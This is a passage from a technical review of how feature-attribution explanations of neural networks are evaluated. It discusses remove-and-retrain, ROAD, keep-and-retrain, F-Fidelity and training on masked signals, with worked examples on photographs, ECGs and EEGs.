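5. Do the same for larger shares, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and for a random ranking.

Removing the features that a good ranking puts first should reduce the new networks' accuracy much more than removing features at random. The Google study also included an edge filter as a control, because it ranks pixels without using the network.

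Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test data because both contain the same kind of gap. Sara Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. For example, if we overwrite parts of the heartbeats in Kachuee and colleagues' dataset with zeros before training, long runs of zeros no longer indicate only a fast heart rate, so a new network learns to rely on them less.

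Retraining takes a lot of computing time. The Google study tested 18 pixel rankings on three collections of photographs and, for each of five shares of the pixels, both removed and kept the top-ranked ones. That made 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 trainings. Networks for short signals take much less time to train, so computing time is less of an obstacle there.

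### Results on photographs and toy data

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the untouched photographs correctly. When the team replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the unchanged network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. Therefore, only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost by the unchanged network were due to missing information that no retraining could recover.

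The three basic attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) had seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than random scores at every share of pixels removed. SmoothGrad did not help. Squared SmoothGrad did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image.

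The team also checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the answer. The formula was

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the answer depending only on whether z > 0

Here η is a disturbance that affects all 16 features, ε is independent noise, and a is zero for twelve of the features. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The model quickly lost accuracy when it was not retrained, but the retrained model lost none until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained. The team concluded that testing without retraining makes a completely wrong ranking look good.

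That conclusion needs a qualification. Least squares gives the features weights proportional to

a − d × (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

These weights are not zero for the twelve features because the model uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Removing the twelve lets the disturbance through, so the unchanged model did depend on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the remaining four. Retraining therefore correctly shows that the prediction can be made without the twelve features, but wrongly suggests that the original model didn't use them. An ECG network could likewise use a lead that mostly records the slow drift caused by breathing to subtract that drift from the other leads.

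### Two identical pulses

Repetition in a signal causes a similar problem. Suppose each recording has 100 readings and contains weak noise and two identical pulses, at readings 21 to 25 and 71 to 75. Both pulses have a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other, and the classes are equally common. A network has learned to classify the recordings using only the first pulse.

| Readings removed | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy of a retrained network |
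|---|---|---|
| First pulse | 50% | 100% |
| Second pulse | 100% | 100% |
| Both pulses | 50% | 50% |

A correct explanation marks the first pulse. A retrained network performs just as well without that pulse, because the second pulse contains the same information, so the correct explanation looks useless. It gets the same result as an explanation that marks only the second pulse, which the original network does not use. An explanation that marks both pulses gets the best result once we remove a tenth of the signal, although the original network does not use half of what it marks.

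Real signals are highly redundant. A ten-second ECG contains about ten similar beats, and its leads record overlapping information. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) raises the problem of redundancy for images of handwritten digits, where a retrained model can reach the same accuracy using different pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains the original model.

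Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, especially if it falls more than with random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either those inputs were not useful to the network or other inputs contain the same information. They expect redundancy to appear as a sudden drop in accuracy at a larger share of removed inputs, when the last of the redundant inputs is removed, which is one reason to test several shares. They also advise masking, before retraining, any inputs that the original model is known to ignore.

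Masking the second pulse in advance would fix the example, but we usually want to explain a deep network because we don't know what it ignores. The sudden drop isn't reliable either. If a correct explanation gives all readings outside the first pulse the same score, and we break ties at random, removing half the signal deletes the whole second pulse in only about 2% of recordings, so the retrained network would still be about 99% accurate. The reply is more convincing for comparing methods over many images, provided the networks use most of the available information, but it can't show that an explanation of one particular network is right.

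### When the mask gives away the label

Accuracy can also stay high after retraining because the new network learns to predict the class from the mask. Suppose each recording now contains only one spike, at readings 21 to 25 in one class and 71 to 75 in the other. A correct explanation marks the spike. If we overwrite it with zeros, we leave a flat patch in the same place. The noise is never exactly zero for five readings in a row, so the new network can detect the patch and infer the class from its position. Its accuracy stays at 100%, although removing the spike should reduce it to 50%.

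The example is adapted from one in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues, in which an object is on the left or right of an image. They analyse the leak with mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled signal x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ given M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M given x′)

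The left side is the information the filled signal contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the surviving values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the filled signal is known.

In the spike example, the surviving noise adds nothing, and the mask alone reveals the class, which is one bit of information. If we fill the gap with zeros, the mask is visible in the filled signal, so the last term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If we fill it with fresh background noise, the filled signal shows no trace of the mask, so the last term is one bit. The total is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the retrained network can only guess, which is the correct result.

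Rong and colleagues measured how much masks reveal on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network given the complete photographs. When they replaced pixels with a fixed value, a small network could identify the replaced pixels almost without error.

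*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model additional cues. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had found a related problem in explanation methods that train two models together, one to select features and one to classify from them. The selector can learn to signal the answer through which features it selects, for example by picking the first reading for healthy recordings and the last for faulty ones. To address this, Jethani and colleagues check the selection with a separate classifier that can handle any subset of the input.

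### Filling the gaps less visibly

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues estimate each missing pixel from the pixels around it:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + a little noise

Noisy linear imputation fills in each missing pixel with an average of its neighbours plus some noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. The noise prevents a network from recognising a filled-in pixel as the exact average of its neighbours.

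They then compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the methods in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Fixed value | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
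| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings after imputation, so they concluded that it was unnecessary. The resulting test is called ROAD, for remove and debias. Testing one attribution method with ROAD took 33 seconds, about 1% of the 3,903 seconds needed with ROAR.

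Another advantage of skipping retraining is that the test evaluates the original network again. In the two-pulse example, removing the first pulse would reduce that network to guessing, as it should. The high correlations also suggest that such redundancy did not distort the rankings much on these photographs. However, all eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, and two tests can agree because they share a bias.

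For a signal, ROAD would set each missing reading to the average of its two direct neighbours. Solving these equations together across a gap gives a straight line between its two ends, so the method becomes linear interpolation plus noise.

Filling a gap with a line plus noise hides the mask better when the gap is short. In the autoregressive signal from earlier, the differences between adjacent readings have a standard deviation of 0.32. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 to the line gives steps of the same size, so a short gap would be hard to spot. In the middle of a gap of 21 readings, though, true readings would scatter around their best estimate with a standard deviation of 0.71, about three times that of the noise, so the filled stretch stays too close to the line. The method works even less well on a heartbeat, because a line across the QRS complex leaves a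 beat without a spike, which a network can easily learn to detect.

*Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) gives an idea of the size of the problem on PEMS03, a set of road traffic measurements. Linear interpolation had an error of 0.148 for scattered missing points and 1.098 for missing blocks. Copying the value from one period earlier had errors of 0.349 and 0.330, respectively. In a heart recording, copying this way would fill a gap with the matching part of the previous beat. The result would look natural, but if every beat shows the same abnormality, it would restore the evidence we meant to remove.

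### A preference for blurred maps

Even a well-hidden mask affects how much information is lost. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows this using the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If we blur a map of importance scores by a fixed rule, without looking at the network or the data again, the blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original did. A sound test of explanations should therefore not generally score the blurred map higher.

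They blurred maps from nine sources, including two controls that ignore the network, for three collections of photographs. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. One filter averaged each score with its neighbours, and the other replaced each score with the highest one nearby. Averaging improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and using the highest score improved it in 74 of 81. Under ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small.

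Their proof can be illustrated with two features that are independent coin flips and a label that always equals the first. Some networks rely on the first feature, while others have been badly trained and rely on the second. A correct explanation of a bad network names the second feature, but it scores poorly because a model retrained without that feature can still predict the label from the first. A rule that names the first feature for every network gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about any of them.

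Song and colleagues trace the preference for blur to the shape of the mask. They retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, after removing either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither mask depends on the network, yet the retrained accuracies were very different:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
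| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle does more damage because, as with long gaps, its contents are hard to infer from the remaining values. Without added blurring, the roughness of the masks explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Smoother methods might also be more faithful, but that can't explain why a fixed filter improves the results.

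Song and colleagues tested only images, but the same bias should appear in signals. The bias is reversed when removed values are replaced with zeros and the network is not retrained, because the extra edges make scattered gaps more damaging. Methods with scattered scores may therefore look too good without retraining and too bad with it. This could partly explain the results of the three basic methods on ImageNet. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which did so well on ImageNet, appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

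Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the maps together with the ROAR scores. For signals, one could also compare each method's masks with random masks that have gaps of the same lengths.

### Negative scores and leftover information

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, offer another reason why respected methods did worse than random. They argue that information about the class often remains after features are removed, and that the new network learns from it. Some of this information is in features that the original network never used, like the second pulse, but they concentrate on a different source, the sign of the scores.

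Many attribution methods give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class. ROAR removes the points with the highest scores first, so strongly negative points stay in the data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a notch appears in every recording of class B, in half the recordings of class A, and nowhere else. The notch gets a positive score in recordings of B, but a negative score in recordings that otherwise look like A, because there it counts against A. ROAR therefore deletes the notch from B and leaves it in A. Before the removal, a recording with a notch had a one in three chance of belonging to A. Afterwards, every recording with a notch belongs to A, so the retrained network can identify those recordings from the notch alone.

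Cai and colleagues prove that such a shared feature becomes more informative about the class where it survives, under conditions that exclude two-class problems. With two classes, the information can shrink. For example, a notch in 80% of B recordings and 20% of A recordings carries 0.28 bits of information about the class before the removal and 0.11 bits after it. Some information remains, but the problem is probably milder for two-class datasets such as FordA and FordB.

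The simplest remedy is to rank points by the absolute value of their scores. Squared maps already ignore the sign, which may have improved their results in the Google study. But this can't be the main reason they did well, because squaring alone only moved the three basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better.

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring points, removes the rest and trains a new network, so high accuracy is a good result. To save time and stay closer to the original network, they also propose fine-tuning, which continues training from the original weights. The fastest version updates only the last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain. This version can also handle the two-pulse example. If the earlier layers discard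 the second pulse, retraining the last layer can't recover it, so accuracy would fall to chance when the first pulse is removed.

The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, first for random scores and then for Integrated Gradients. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

| Test | Good result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
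| ROAR | Low | 78.6 / 97.0 | 63.3 / 79.5 | 60.2 / 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain | High | 78.6 / 99.0 | 63.3 / 83.9 | 60.2 / 72.0 |
| Keep and fine-tune the last layer | High | 32.9 / 96.5 | 19.1 / 31.6 | 15.3 / 36.3 |
| Remove by size and fine-tune the last layer | Low | 32.9 / 11.4 | 19.1 / 19.7 | 15.3 / 13.2 |

Under ROAR, Integrated Gradients looks worse than random on all three datasets. Under both tests that keep the top pixels, it is clearly better than random and better than plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Cai and colleagues take this ranking as a success because they expected it from theory.

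This is weak support for the new tests. Integrated Gradients again resembles the test, because its reference value also fills the gaps. Mask leakage is still present, and now it raises the explanation's score, because the positions of the pixels that we keep can trace the outline of a digit and so increase the accuracy. In the worst case, an explanation could mark the first reading of every recording in one class and the last reading in the other. It would get a perfect score from keep-and-retrain even if those readings contained only noise. Removing points by size is a useful check, and for CIFAR-10 it shows no advantage over random scores.

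Sara Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and found that it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed and squared maps, which exaggerated how well ROAR separates methods.

Cai and colleagues also ran the two last-layer tests on ImageNet. With half the pixels removed, ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 50.1% when the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients were kept, compared with 38.1% when random pixels were kept. On SwinT, a transformer network, the gap was smaller (52.0% against 45.4%), and removing the top pixels lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel out in Integrated Gradients. For example, if a model squares the difference between two inputs, the method gives both inputs a score of zero when they are equal and the reference is zero. The same could happen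 with a network that looks for steps between adjacent readings. The SwinT result shows that the tests don't always favour Integrated Gradients, but also that the expected order of methods, which Cai and colleagues used to justify the tests, does not always hold.

### Emotion recognition in autism

Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, applied ROAR to electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The 88 young participants, 40 of them autistic, each looked at 48 photographs of happy, sad, angry or fearful faces. For each person, a network learned from 47 recordings to recognise the emotion in the photograph and was tested on the remaining one, with each recording left out in turn. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds and had 30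 channels of 752 readings. The networks were right 93% of the time for the autistic participants and 86% for the others. The participants themselves named the correct emotion 78% and 82% of the time, respectively.

Mayor-Torres and colleagues averaged the maps over the participants in each group and over all four emotions, whereas the usual procedure ranks the points of each recording separately. They turned each group's average into one mask and applied it to every recording in that group. Because the mask is the same for all four emotions, the model can't infer the emotion from it, which rules out the leak in the spike example. But the test only evaluates a group's average map, so it can't show whether the explanation of any single recording is faithful. A region that matters for only one emotion may also disappear in the average.

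They compared five attribution methods with random masks and with masks made of slices, each covering 47 consecutive readings (about 94 milliseconds) in one channel. The results depended on the setting for how much to remove. SmoothGrad differed significantly from the random mask at the two highest settings, while squared SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation differed significantly from it at a low setting. For SmoothGrad, removing whole slices lowered accuracy more than removing single points from the same map, as expected if long gaps destroy more information. PatternNet, another of the five, showed the opposite at one setting.

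These comparisons are hard to interpret. The random mask removed half the points, so at other settings the masks can differ in how many points they remove as well as in how they rank them. The paper also describes higher settings as removing more points, but its formula removes points whose relevance is above the setting, so a higher setting should remove fewer. The discussion recommends squared SmoothGrad, mainly because it is easy to implement, but the conclusion names three other methods as the more reliable ones.

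Mayor-Torres and colleagues also report that the maps emphasise activity more than half a second after the face appears, in line with earlier research on emotion recognition. A loss of accuracy after retraining would support the claim that this late activity contains information about the emotion. It would be weaker evidence that the original networks relied on this activity, because EEG channels contain much of the same information and a network may use only some of them.

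Later brain studies have used retraining in similar ways. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used ROAR to compare seven attribution methods on brain scans from 884 people. It found gradient-based methods, particularly Integrated Gradients, the most reliable. This is the reverse of the ImageNet result, but the network's inputs were correlations between brain regions, which have no time order and no neighbouring points from which to fill a gap. *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics* kept only the top-ranked features and trained a support vector machine on them, a different kind of model from the network it was explaining. These features gave far better predictions than random ones, which is good evidence that they contain information about the diagnosis, but a support vector machine may use them quite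 differently from the original network.

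## Training the model on masked signals in advance

Remove-and-retrain keeps masked signals from being out-of-distribution by training new networks on them after the explanation, so it doesn't test the original network. Masking signals at random during the original training avoids this problem because the same network can be both explained and tested. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) developed this design for signals in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* and released it as a software library, InterpretTime.

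### Random blocks of noise

For each batch of training signals, Turbé and colleagues randomly choose a share of the signal to mask (0 to 80%) and a block length (1 to 7 steps). They overwrite blocks of that length with normal noise that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, like their normalised signals. The test later overwrites the important points with the same kind of noise. They conclude that no distribution shift remains, so any drop in the output must reflect lost information.

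Because the training masks are placed at random, the network, unlike a retrained one, can't learn to infer the class from their positions. But if a mask is visible, the network may still be able to infer what it hides. Suppose again that a spike occurs early in one class and late in the other. If noise covers the early position and the late position has no spike, the spike must have been early. A network trained on many such masks can learn to make this inference, so its output may hardly change when the spike is masked, even if the explanation used to choose the mask was correct.

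The study used three kinds of network (convolutional, recurrent and transformer) and three datasets. The first dataset is artificial, and each recording has six channels of 500 steps with a slow sine wave as background. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster sine wave, 100 steps long, at a random time, and each of the other four has a 50% chance of containing a square wave as a distraction. The fast sine waves have frequencies between 10 and 50, and the network has to classify each recording by whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. It therefore has to detect both waves and can't succeed by comparing average levels.

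The second dataset contains 6,877 twelve-lead ECGs, of which 1,857 show right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. Turbé and colleagues gave the networks one average 0.9-second beat per lead. The third dataset is FordA, the engine recordings described earlier. Accuracy on new signals was above 92% on the first two datasets, but on FordA it ranged from 77% for the recurrent network to 94% for the convolutional one.

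### Two measures of the drop

For a signal X, its masked version X′ and the network's probability f for the class, the normalised drop is

drop = (f(X) − f(X′)) / f(X)

Turbé and colleagues rank only the points with positive scores. They mask the top 5% of these points, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and finally all of them, and plot the drop against the share of the whole signal masked. The first measure, A, is the area under this curve. Attribution methods give positive scores to different numbers of points, so Turbé and colleagues extend each curve horizontally from its last value to the right edge of the plot.

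This extension rewards methods that cause a large drop with few points. Suppose the drop rises in a straight line to 0.9 and then stays there. The area is 0.045 + 0.81 = 0.855 if the rise takes 10% of the signal, but only 0.225 + 0.45 = 0.675 if it takes 50%.

The second measure also uses B, the area when the lowest positive scores go first:

combined score = A × (1 − B) / (A + 1 − B)

The score is high only if the top points matter a lot and the bottom points matter little. The formula leaves out the factor of two in an ordinary harmonic mean, so the highest possible score is 0.5.

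These are some of the results for A:

| Ranking | Artificial data, transformer | ECG, recurrent | ECG, convolutional | ECG, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.943 | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.943 | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.929 | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.652 | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
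| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders, came first or joint first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepLiftSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over several reference signals) did best. DeepLiftSHAP also had the highest combined score for convolutional networks on all three datasets. On FordA, Shapley sampling scored 0.380 to 0.650, compared with 0.181 to 0.248 for random scores. Shapley sampling also takes the most computing time.

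Turbé and colleagues write that masking the top-ranked points always caused a larger drop than masking random ones, but KernelSHAP scored below random in four of the nine combinations. KernelSHAP also did badly in the tests by Šimić and colleagues, who used many replacement values and did not mask the training data. Two tests this different are unlikely to share an artefact, so the finding that KernelSHAP performs poorly is probably sound.

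The map for one patient with right bundle branch block illustrates how a validated method could help a clinician. Shapley sampling marked a single compact region, which matches a feature that cardiologists look for, whereas KernelSHAP marked scattered points. The map also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although the usual diagnostic criteria involve others too. This could be a weakness in practice, for example if that lead is noisy. However, this is only one patient, and a map that agrees with cardiologists may still not be faithful to the model.

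### Ranks and shares

Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the size of a score is meaningful. All six methods are designed to divide the output into additive contributions. If they do this, masking the points that hold 30% of the positive relevance should cause 30% of the drop that comes from masking all the points with positive relevance. None of the methods produced this result. Turbé and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.1 indicates that a point matters more than one with a score of 0.05, but not that it accounts for 10% of the prediction.

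The practical advice is sensible, but the attribution methods may not be entirely responsible. They used average or randomly chosen recordings as their reference, whereas the test filled the gaps with noise. Even exact Shapley values can violate the rule. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of two pulses is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, yet removing only one leaves the output at 1.

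### How many test masks does the training cover?

The model is trained on random masks, but the masks in the test are chosen by importance, and important points often lie close together. To allow for this, Turbé and colleagues based the block lengths on the stretches of points in their datasets with scores above the median positive score, and the 80% limit on the share of points that usually get positive scores. However, six of the eleven masking steps go past the median, and the stretches can only grow or merge as more points are masked, so the later masks may contain much longer blocks.

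In the artificial data, a perfect explanation could mark both 100-step waves from end to end. Suppose the training uses its strongest setting, with seven-step blocks covering 80% of the signal on average, and places the blocks independently so that they can overlap. The blocks then have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of completely covering a given wave, and about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of completely covering both if each channel has its own mask. At the average share of 40%, the chance for a single wave is less than one in a billion.

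Short masked blocks can also be unfamiliar to the network if they are all in one place. Masking 50 steps of one wave and nothing else alters less than 2% of the recording's 3,000 values, but a random mask of the same total size would hit that wave fewer than twice on average. The training data included heavily masked waves and nearly intact recordings, but hardly ever a heavily masked wave in a nearly intact recording.

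How much this matters depends on the network. The convolutional network for the artificial data has three layers of filters, each 11 steps wide, so each output of the last layer depends on only 31 neighbouring steps. The strongest training masks completely cover about a tenth of these windows, which should be enough for the filters to learn from. The recurrent network and the transformer combine information over the whole recording, so unusual combinations may affect them more.

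None of these studies measured what share of the test masks resemble the training masks. That share is probably high in the early steps and lower in the later ones. The random baseline can't reveal the problem, because training covers random masks best. The gap between 0.943 for Shapley sampling and 0.407 for random scores may therefore include an artefact of unknown size. The study also didn't compare these networks with ones trained on intact signals, so we can't tell how much the masked training changed the rankings.

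A better control would shift each mask to another time or channel, which keeps its shape but changes what it hides. One could also test directly whether masked inputs are out of distribution for the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned language models on masked text, then used an out-of-distribution test to verify that masked inputs were in distribution for the fine-tuned models. A similar test for signals would have to use the masks that the attribution methods produce.

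### Scattered pixels and squares

Results on photographs suggest that the shape of the training masks does matter. The method that Brocki and Chung used to train networks on masked photographs is called feature perturbation augmentation. It alters a random half of the training batches in two ways:

1. Draw a probability between 0 and 30%, and set each pixel to zero with that probability.
2. Give each pixel a 1% chance of starting a square of zeros, with a side between 1 and 10 pixels.

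These are the settings for ImageNet and for Food101, a set of food photographs. For the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10, the squares were at most 3 pixels wide but more frequent. Brocki and Chung compared this mixture of masked pixels and squares with random erasing, an older method that overwrites one rectangle in a training image. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the output of networks trained with random erasing fell immediately, as did that of networks trained without masking. The output of networks trained with the mixture rose at first. Training with erased rectangles therefore gave little protection against masking scattered pixels. For signals, conversely, training on short masked blocks may give little protection against long ones.

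The initial rise makes sense because the lowest-ranked pixels are evidence against the class, so removing them should help. In an ordinary network, artefacts may hide this effect. The area between the two perturbation curves on Food101 changed as follows:

| Ranking | Ordinary training | Training with masked pixels and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times pixel value | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
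| SmoothGrad times pixel value | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, sign ignored | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Only methods that use the sign of the scores gained much. Squared SmoothGrad, previously the best of nine rankings, fell to fourth. Brocki and Chung take this as evidence that the test has become more reliable, but the explanations themselves may have improved instead. Training with zeros may make a network respond more regularly when pixels are set to zero, which would suit methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value.

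The augmentation lowered accuracy on intact photographs from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

### Limiting what the test removes

One can also bring the test closer to the training by removing less. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine this with fine-tuning a copy of the network:

1. Copy the original network and fine-tune the copy on signals with up to 10% of their values masked at random.
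2. Explain the original network's prediction and take the s values with the highest scores.
3. Mask a random half of those s values, but never more than 10% of the whole signal, and check whether the copy still predicts the right class.
4. Repeat the third step 50 times with different random choices, and subtract the average accuracy from the accuracy on intact signals.

They do the same for the values outside the top s, where the loss should be small. For a recording with 600 steps and 17 channels, or 10,200 values, the limit is 1,020. The test therefore removes half of the marked values if the explanation marks the top 2,040, but only a fifth if it marks 5,100.

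Removing a random half also makes the masks of different methods more alike. Suppose one method marks a solid block of 200 points in a single channel and another marks 200 isolated points. Masking all the points creates 2 edges for the block and 400 for the isolated points. Masking a random half creates about 100 and 200, so the scattered method has much less of an unfair advantage. But scattered gaps remove little information, so even a correct explanation may cause only a small drop.

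Because of the limit, the turning point in the score as s grows can also indicate how many points matter. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 points matter equally and the rest don't matter. With s = 200, the test removes 100 points, all of them important. With s = 400, it still removes 100, but only about 50 of them are important, so the drop is smaller. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions like these, the score rises until s reaches the true number of important points, and eventually falls.

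To evaluate the test itself, they added increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from Integrated Gradients. More noise should mean a worse explanation, so the correct ranking is known. They used two datasets: PAM, which has recordings of eight human activities, and Boiler, which has sensor data on mechanical faults, with 20 channels and 36 time steps. The table shows how well four tests recovered the ranking. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse, with signs flipped where the original convention was the opposite. "Partial removal" masks a random part of the chosen values but does not fine-tune the network.

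| Setting | Ordinary masking | Remove and retrain | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, convolutional, top values removed | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional, other values removed | 0.96 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, recurrent, top values removed | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, recurrent, other values removed | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Boiler, convolutional, other values removed | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

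In the first row, ordinary masking tended to rank the noisier explanations higher. We would expect this if scattered masks do extra damage, since noise scatters the top-ranked points. On PAM with the recurrent network, all four tests had perfect scores on this measure.

Partial removal alone recovered the full ranking in four of the five rows, so most of the improvement on signals seems to come from removing less rather than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for the recurrent network on Boiler.

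Accuracy under random masking supports this reading. Masking 10% of the Boiler values lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 80.1% to 61.5% before fine-tuning, but only from 77.2% to 73.2% afterwards. The convolutional network's accuracy fell almost as much after fine-tuning (from 86.4% to 63.9%) as before (from 82.2% to 57.9%). Some of that drop may come from lost information, but the recurrent network's results show that most of the answers could still be recovered from the masked signals. Training on masks therefore doesn't guarantee that a network handles them well, even when the test masks are random too.

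F-Fidelity also doesn't fully solve the coverage problem. If the top fifth of the values forms one block, the test removes half the values in that block, whereas training removed at most about a tenth of the values in an average block. The model was trained on signals with as many values missing in total, but with the gaps spread out rather than concentrated in one place.

Fine-tuning is faster than remove-and-retrain for comparing attribution methods because the same fine-tuned model can be used to test all of them. On small photographs, comparing two methods took 4,026 seconds with fine-tuning and 7,378 seconds with remove-and-retrain. With fine-tuning, each further method would add only the time needed to test it.

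### A network trained on masks is a different network

Someone who has to explain a network already in use, such as one that a hospital has bought, can't change how it was trained. They could train a new network on masked signals, but it may work differently. In the earlier example with two identical pulses, the original network used only the first. If training often hides the first pulse, a network that also uses the second will make fewer mistakes, so the training favours using both. Removing the first pulse would then leave the new network's output unchanged, and a correct explanation of the original network would fail a test run on the new one.

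F-Fidelity is open to this objection because it explains the original network but runs its test on the copy. Its light masking reduces the risk. If each reading has a 10% chance of being masked, a five-reading pulse is masked completely only once in 100,000 times, so fine-tuning puts little pressure on the copy to learn the second pulse. On photographs, Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy more tolerant of missing pixels but lowered its agreement with the original network's predictions. They also found that the two networks' GradCAM maps looked alike on a few photographs. Neither check rules out a change in the features used, because two networks can predict the same class from different features.

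The objection doesn't apply if the network trained on masks is the one people will use. Turbé and colleagues, like Brocki and Chung, explain and test the same network, so their scores describe that network and not an earlier version. Masked training therefore best suits people who are still building a model. People who can't retrain their model can use partial removal without fine-tuning, or test with several replacement values, as Šimić and colleagues do.

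*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) criticises a perturbation framework of this kind for covering only deep learning classifiers, which were not the most accurate for signals with several channels. Other classifiers could also be trained on masked data, but the gains seen with neural networks may not carry over.

Baer and colleagues mention a later study that extended InterpretTime by averaging over several replacements and masking whole chunks of the signal. This makes the result depend less on one kind of noise, but it widens the range of masks that training has to cover. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on short blocks of noise to handle long chunks of zeros.

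### Differences between signals

An average drop can hide complete failures on individual signals. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example from a four-channel version of the artificial dataset, where masking the top 15% of points chosen by DeepLiftSHAP caused an average drop of 0.66. Of the four recordings shown, two had a large drop, with the chosen points clustered in the fast waves, and two had a tiny drop, with the points spread over the whole recording. A doctor with one patient's ECG needs to know how often the drop is tiny.

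Wei and colleagues therefore measure the skewness and excess kurtosis of the drops over all the test signals. The skewness is negative if most drops are large and a few are small, and the excess kurtosis is high if most drops are close together and a few are far away. They call a method robust if the skewness is strongly negative and the kurtosis is high.

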